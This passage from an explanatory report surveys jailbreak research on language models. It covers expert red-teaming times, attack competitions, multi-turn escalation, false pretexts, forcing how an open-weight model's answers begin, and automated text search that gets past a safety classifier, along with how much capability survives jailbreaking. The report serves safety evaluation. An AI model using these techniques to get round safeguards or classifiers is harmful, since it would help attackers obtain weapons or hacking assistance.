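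Davies called time a "pretty rough metric". The team broke the older model in ten minutes with a public attack it already knew, so that time includes little or no discovery. If somebody published the method that took seven hours, the next attacker might also need only minutes. But the specialists' techniques had improved over two years, so the newer model may have been better protected than the times suggest.

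AISI's record of breaking every system it tested is consistent with the tests in which FAR.AI found no successful attacks. The models were different, and an expert who can learn from each refusal is more likely to break a model than a fixed list of prompts is.

### Why a more capable model isn't necessarily safer

Davies showed data from a public competition that AISI ran with the testing company Gray Swan, in which more capable models resisted jailbreaks slightly better. Scores on a test of scientific knowledge and reasoning accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097, according to the summary of the talk). Davies attributed most of the improvement in resistance to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training.

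A July 2026 comparison by F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security vendor, fits this explanation. Most of the latest flagship models scored between 38% and 53% on capability, but the group's scores on the security index ranged from 16.25 to 93.08. Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 came within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 on capability but scored only 46.58 on security.

AISI saw much less progress on open-weight models, because attackers can alter them directly. FAR.AI has since published an example in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when the researchers asked directly, and with up to 99.4% when they started each of its answers with the same short text.

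Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can control how its answers begin, but the provider of a hosted model can forbid this. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's study of the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adds that a developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. A shared jailbreak can therefore keep working on those copies indefinitely, unlike the 2023 ChatGPT prompts that OpenAI blocked within months.

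### One message or several

In November 2025 Cisco used its own product, AI Defense, to test eight open-weight models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama. According to IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks*, multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-message attacks. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so where the ratio was ten, single messages worked at most 10% of the time. A large ratio can therefore mean that a model resists single messages well, not that it is unusually weak overall.

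The ratio also doesn't show why the longer attacks did better. They may have built up a convincing pretext, used different wording or just had more chances. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, separated these explanations better by sending seven closed models the same final request both alone and at the end of a five-message conversation that began harmlessly. They used 1,000 scenarios about crime and 500 about offensive views.

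| Model | Crime: request alone | Crime: after conversation | Offensive views: request alone | Offensive views: after conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
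| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For crime, the conversation raised the success rate against every OpenAI model, by between 2.6 and 32.8 percentage points. It made almost no difference against the Claude and Gemini models, and for offensive views it sometimes lowered the success rate. Developers have since replaced all seven models, so the table is better evidence about the method than about current products.

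The request about crime included a false professional reason even when it was sent alone, so the "alone" columns don't show success rates without a jailbreak. On GPT-5, that single message worked 28.9% of the time, and adding the four earlier messages raised the rate by 15 points. Unit 42 had also found that a good pretext in one message could beat a multi-turn attack. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that a safety system should judge the last request again without the earlier conversation. This should help against gradual escalation, but not against task splitting.

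### Public attack competitions

Competitions use many more attackers than a laboratory can hire, and they can test agents as well as chatbots. In one competition, the contest on planted instructions that Dziemian described, all 13 models failed at least once. Gray Swan, which ran it, has held 19 challenges since September 2024 and paid out more than $1 million in prizes.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers a November 2026 round in which participants attacked 24 models. It lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra as the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL as the easiest, with 11.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 230 attempts on the first model and six on the second. Some participants were no doubt much better than average and others much worse.

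Another set of results on the tracker suggests that success is uneven among testers. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, a success rate of 2.8%. Only 1,179 of them ever succeeded, about 133 times each on average. Repeating a working method is evidently easier than finding one, and the prizes reward repetition.

Gray Swan uses attacks from its competitions to test whether new models will help with chemical and biological weapons. For chemical weapons, one attempt has a 1.4% chance of breaking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates are 2.9% and 6.2%. Both models came out in November 2026, so these figures are among the most current. These rates aren't comparable to the 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra, because an attempt in a competition is a single message, while the weapons tests also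 include multi-turn attacks.

### Whether a jailbroken model is still useful

A jailbreak is of little use to an attacker if it makes the model's answers worse. In 2025 Nikolić and colleagues called this loss the "jailbreak tax". Their work and other early studies suggested that complicated jailbreaks reduce a model's performance considerably, perhaps because the model has to interpret the disguised question as well as answer it. But nobody had measured this loss in the most capable models.

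In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave them multiple-choice tests, mainly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7%. A model that normally got 60 out of 100 questions right would get about 40 after a loss like Haiku's and about 55 after one like Opus's.

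Much of the difference came from encoding, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used. Haiku often failed to decode the question, so it couldn't answer it. Role-play and other jailbreaks without encoding reduced performance very little in every model above Haiku. Most attackers in Talos's logs simply claimed to have permission, which probably reduced performance very little too.

The performance loss was larger on tasks that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, it was 21.8% on the test that demanded the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that demanded the least. In one experiment with an agent, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40% on average. That result is preliminary, but it matters for hacking, which usually takes many steps that depend on each other.

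The most worrying attack in the study was an automated search that keeps adjusting a piece of text until a classifier stops blocking the request. Davies and colleagues had published the technique earlier. It got past Anthropic's classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, and Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its score. Some complicated ciphers also got past the classifier more than half the time, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third.

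FAR.AI left this kind of adaptive attack out of its leaderboard. Zhu and colleagues tested it on earlier Claude models, so their results don't show that Fable 5 would have failed too, but a model can clearly resist fixed prompts and still be vulnerable to a prolonged search.

The finding is more credible because it is inconvenient for Anthropic, which could otherwise have counted the loss of ability as an extra safeguard. However, multiple-choice questions are only a rough substitute for the work an attacker needs done. FAR.AI cites the study to explain why it didn't check whether its jailbroken answers were accurate. Assuming they were accurate is reasonable for strong models, but Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude, and the jailbreaks FAR.AI found were on Grok and Gemini.

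Attackers can also avoid the loss of ability that jailbreaking can cause by choosing a model that doesn't refuse, but that model may be even less capable than a jailbroken one. A 2026 evaluation by British and American government testers, published by NIST, the US standards institute, found that the safeguards of the open-weight Kimi K3 didn't stop it from helping to develop exploits. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5.

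### Why published success rates rarely compare

A success rate depends on the rule for success and on how many answers an attacker may collect. Nguyen and colleagues showed that changing the number of answers can reverse a ranking of methods. They compared a method that wraps the request in layers of fiction with one that rewrites it repeatedly. They tested both on Vicuna, an old open-weight model, and counted a request as a success if any of the final answers passed the judge.

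| Method | Answers allowed per request, first test | Success | Answers allowed per request, second test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered fiction | 1 | 32% | 5 | 66% |
| Repeated rewriting | Up to 25 | 64% | Up to 5 | 16% |

Rewriting led by 32 percentage points in the first test and trailed by 50 in the second. The number of answers doesn't fully explain the reversal, because the second test also cut the number of separate starting points for rewriting from five to one. The second test isn't entirely fair either, because rewriting uses extra calls to the model to revise its prompts.

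The study used three small models and 50 requests, and ran the main experiment only once, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the problem does. FAR.AI counts fixed prompts that work on most requests on a list, AISI counts hours until an expert succeeds, and Gray Swan counts successes per message. Converting one measure into another would require knowing how success varies between requests and how much attackers learn from failure.

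Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve that shows how success rises with the number of attempts, along with the rule for what counts as a success and the cost. They also suggest testing the same requests without a jailbreak, using the same number of attempts, to find out how much of the success comes from the method rather than from asking repeatedly.

Artificial Analysis runs every model through the same set of tests. Its December 2026 index combines four public evaluations with its own test of common jailbreak techniques. This makes models easier to compare, but a single score can hide the differences AISI found between subjects, and developers can train their models against techniques that stay the same.
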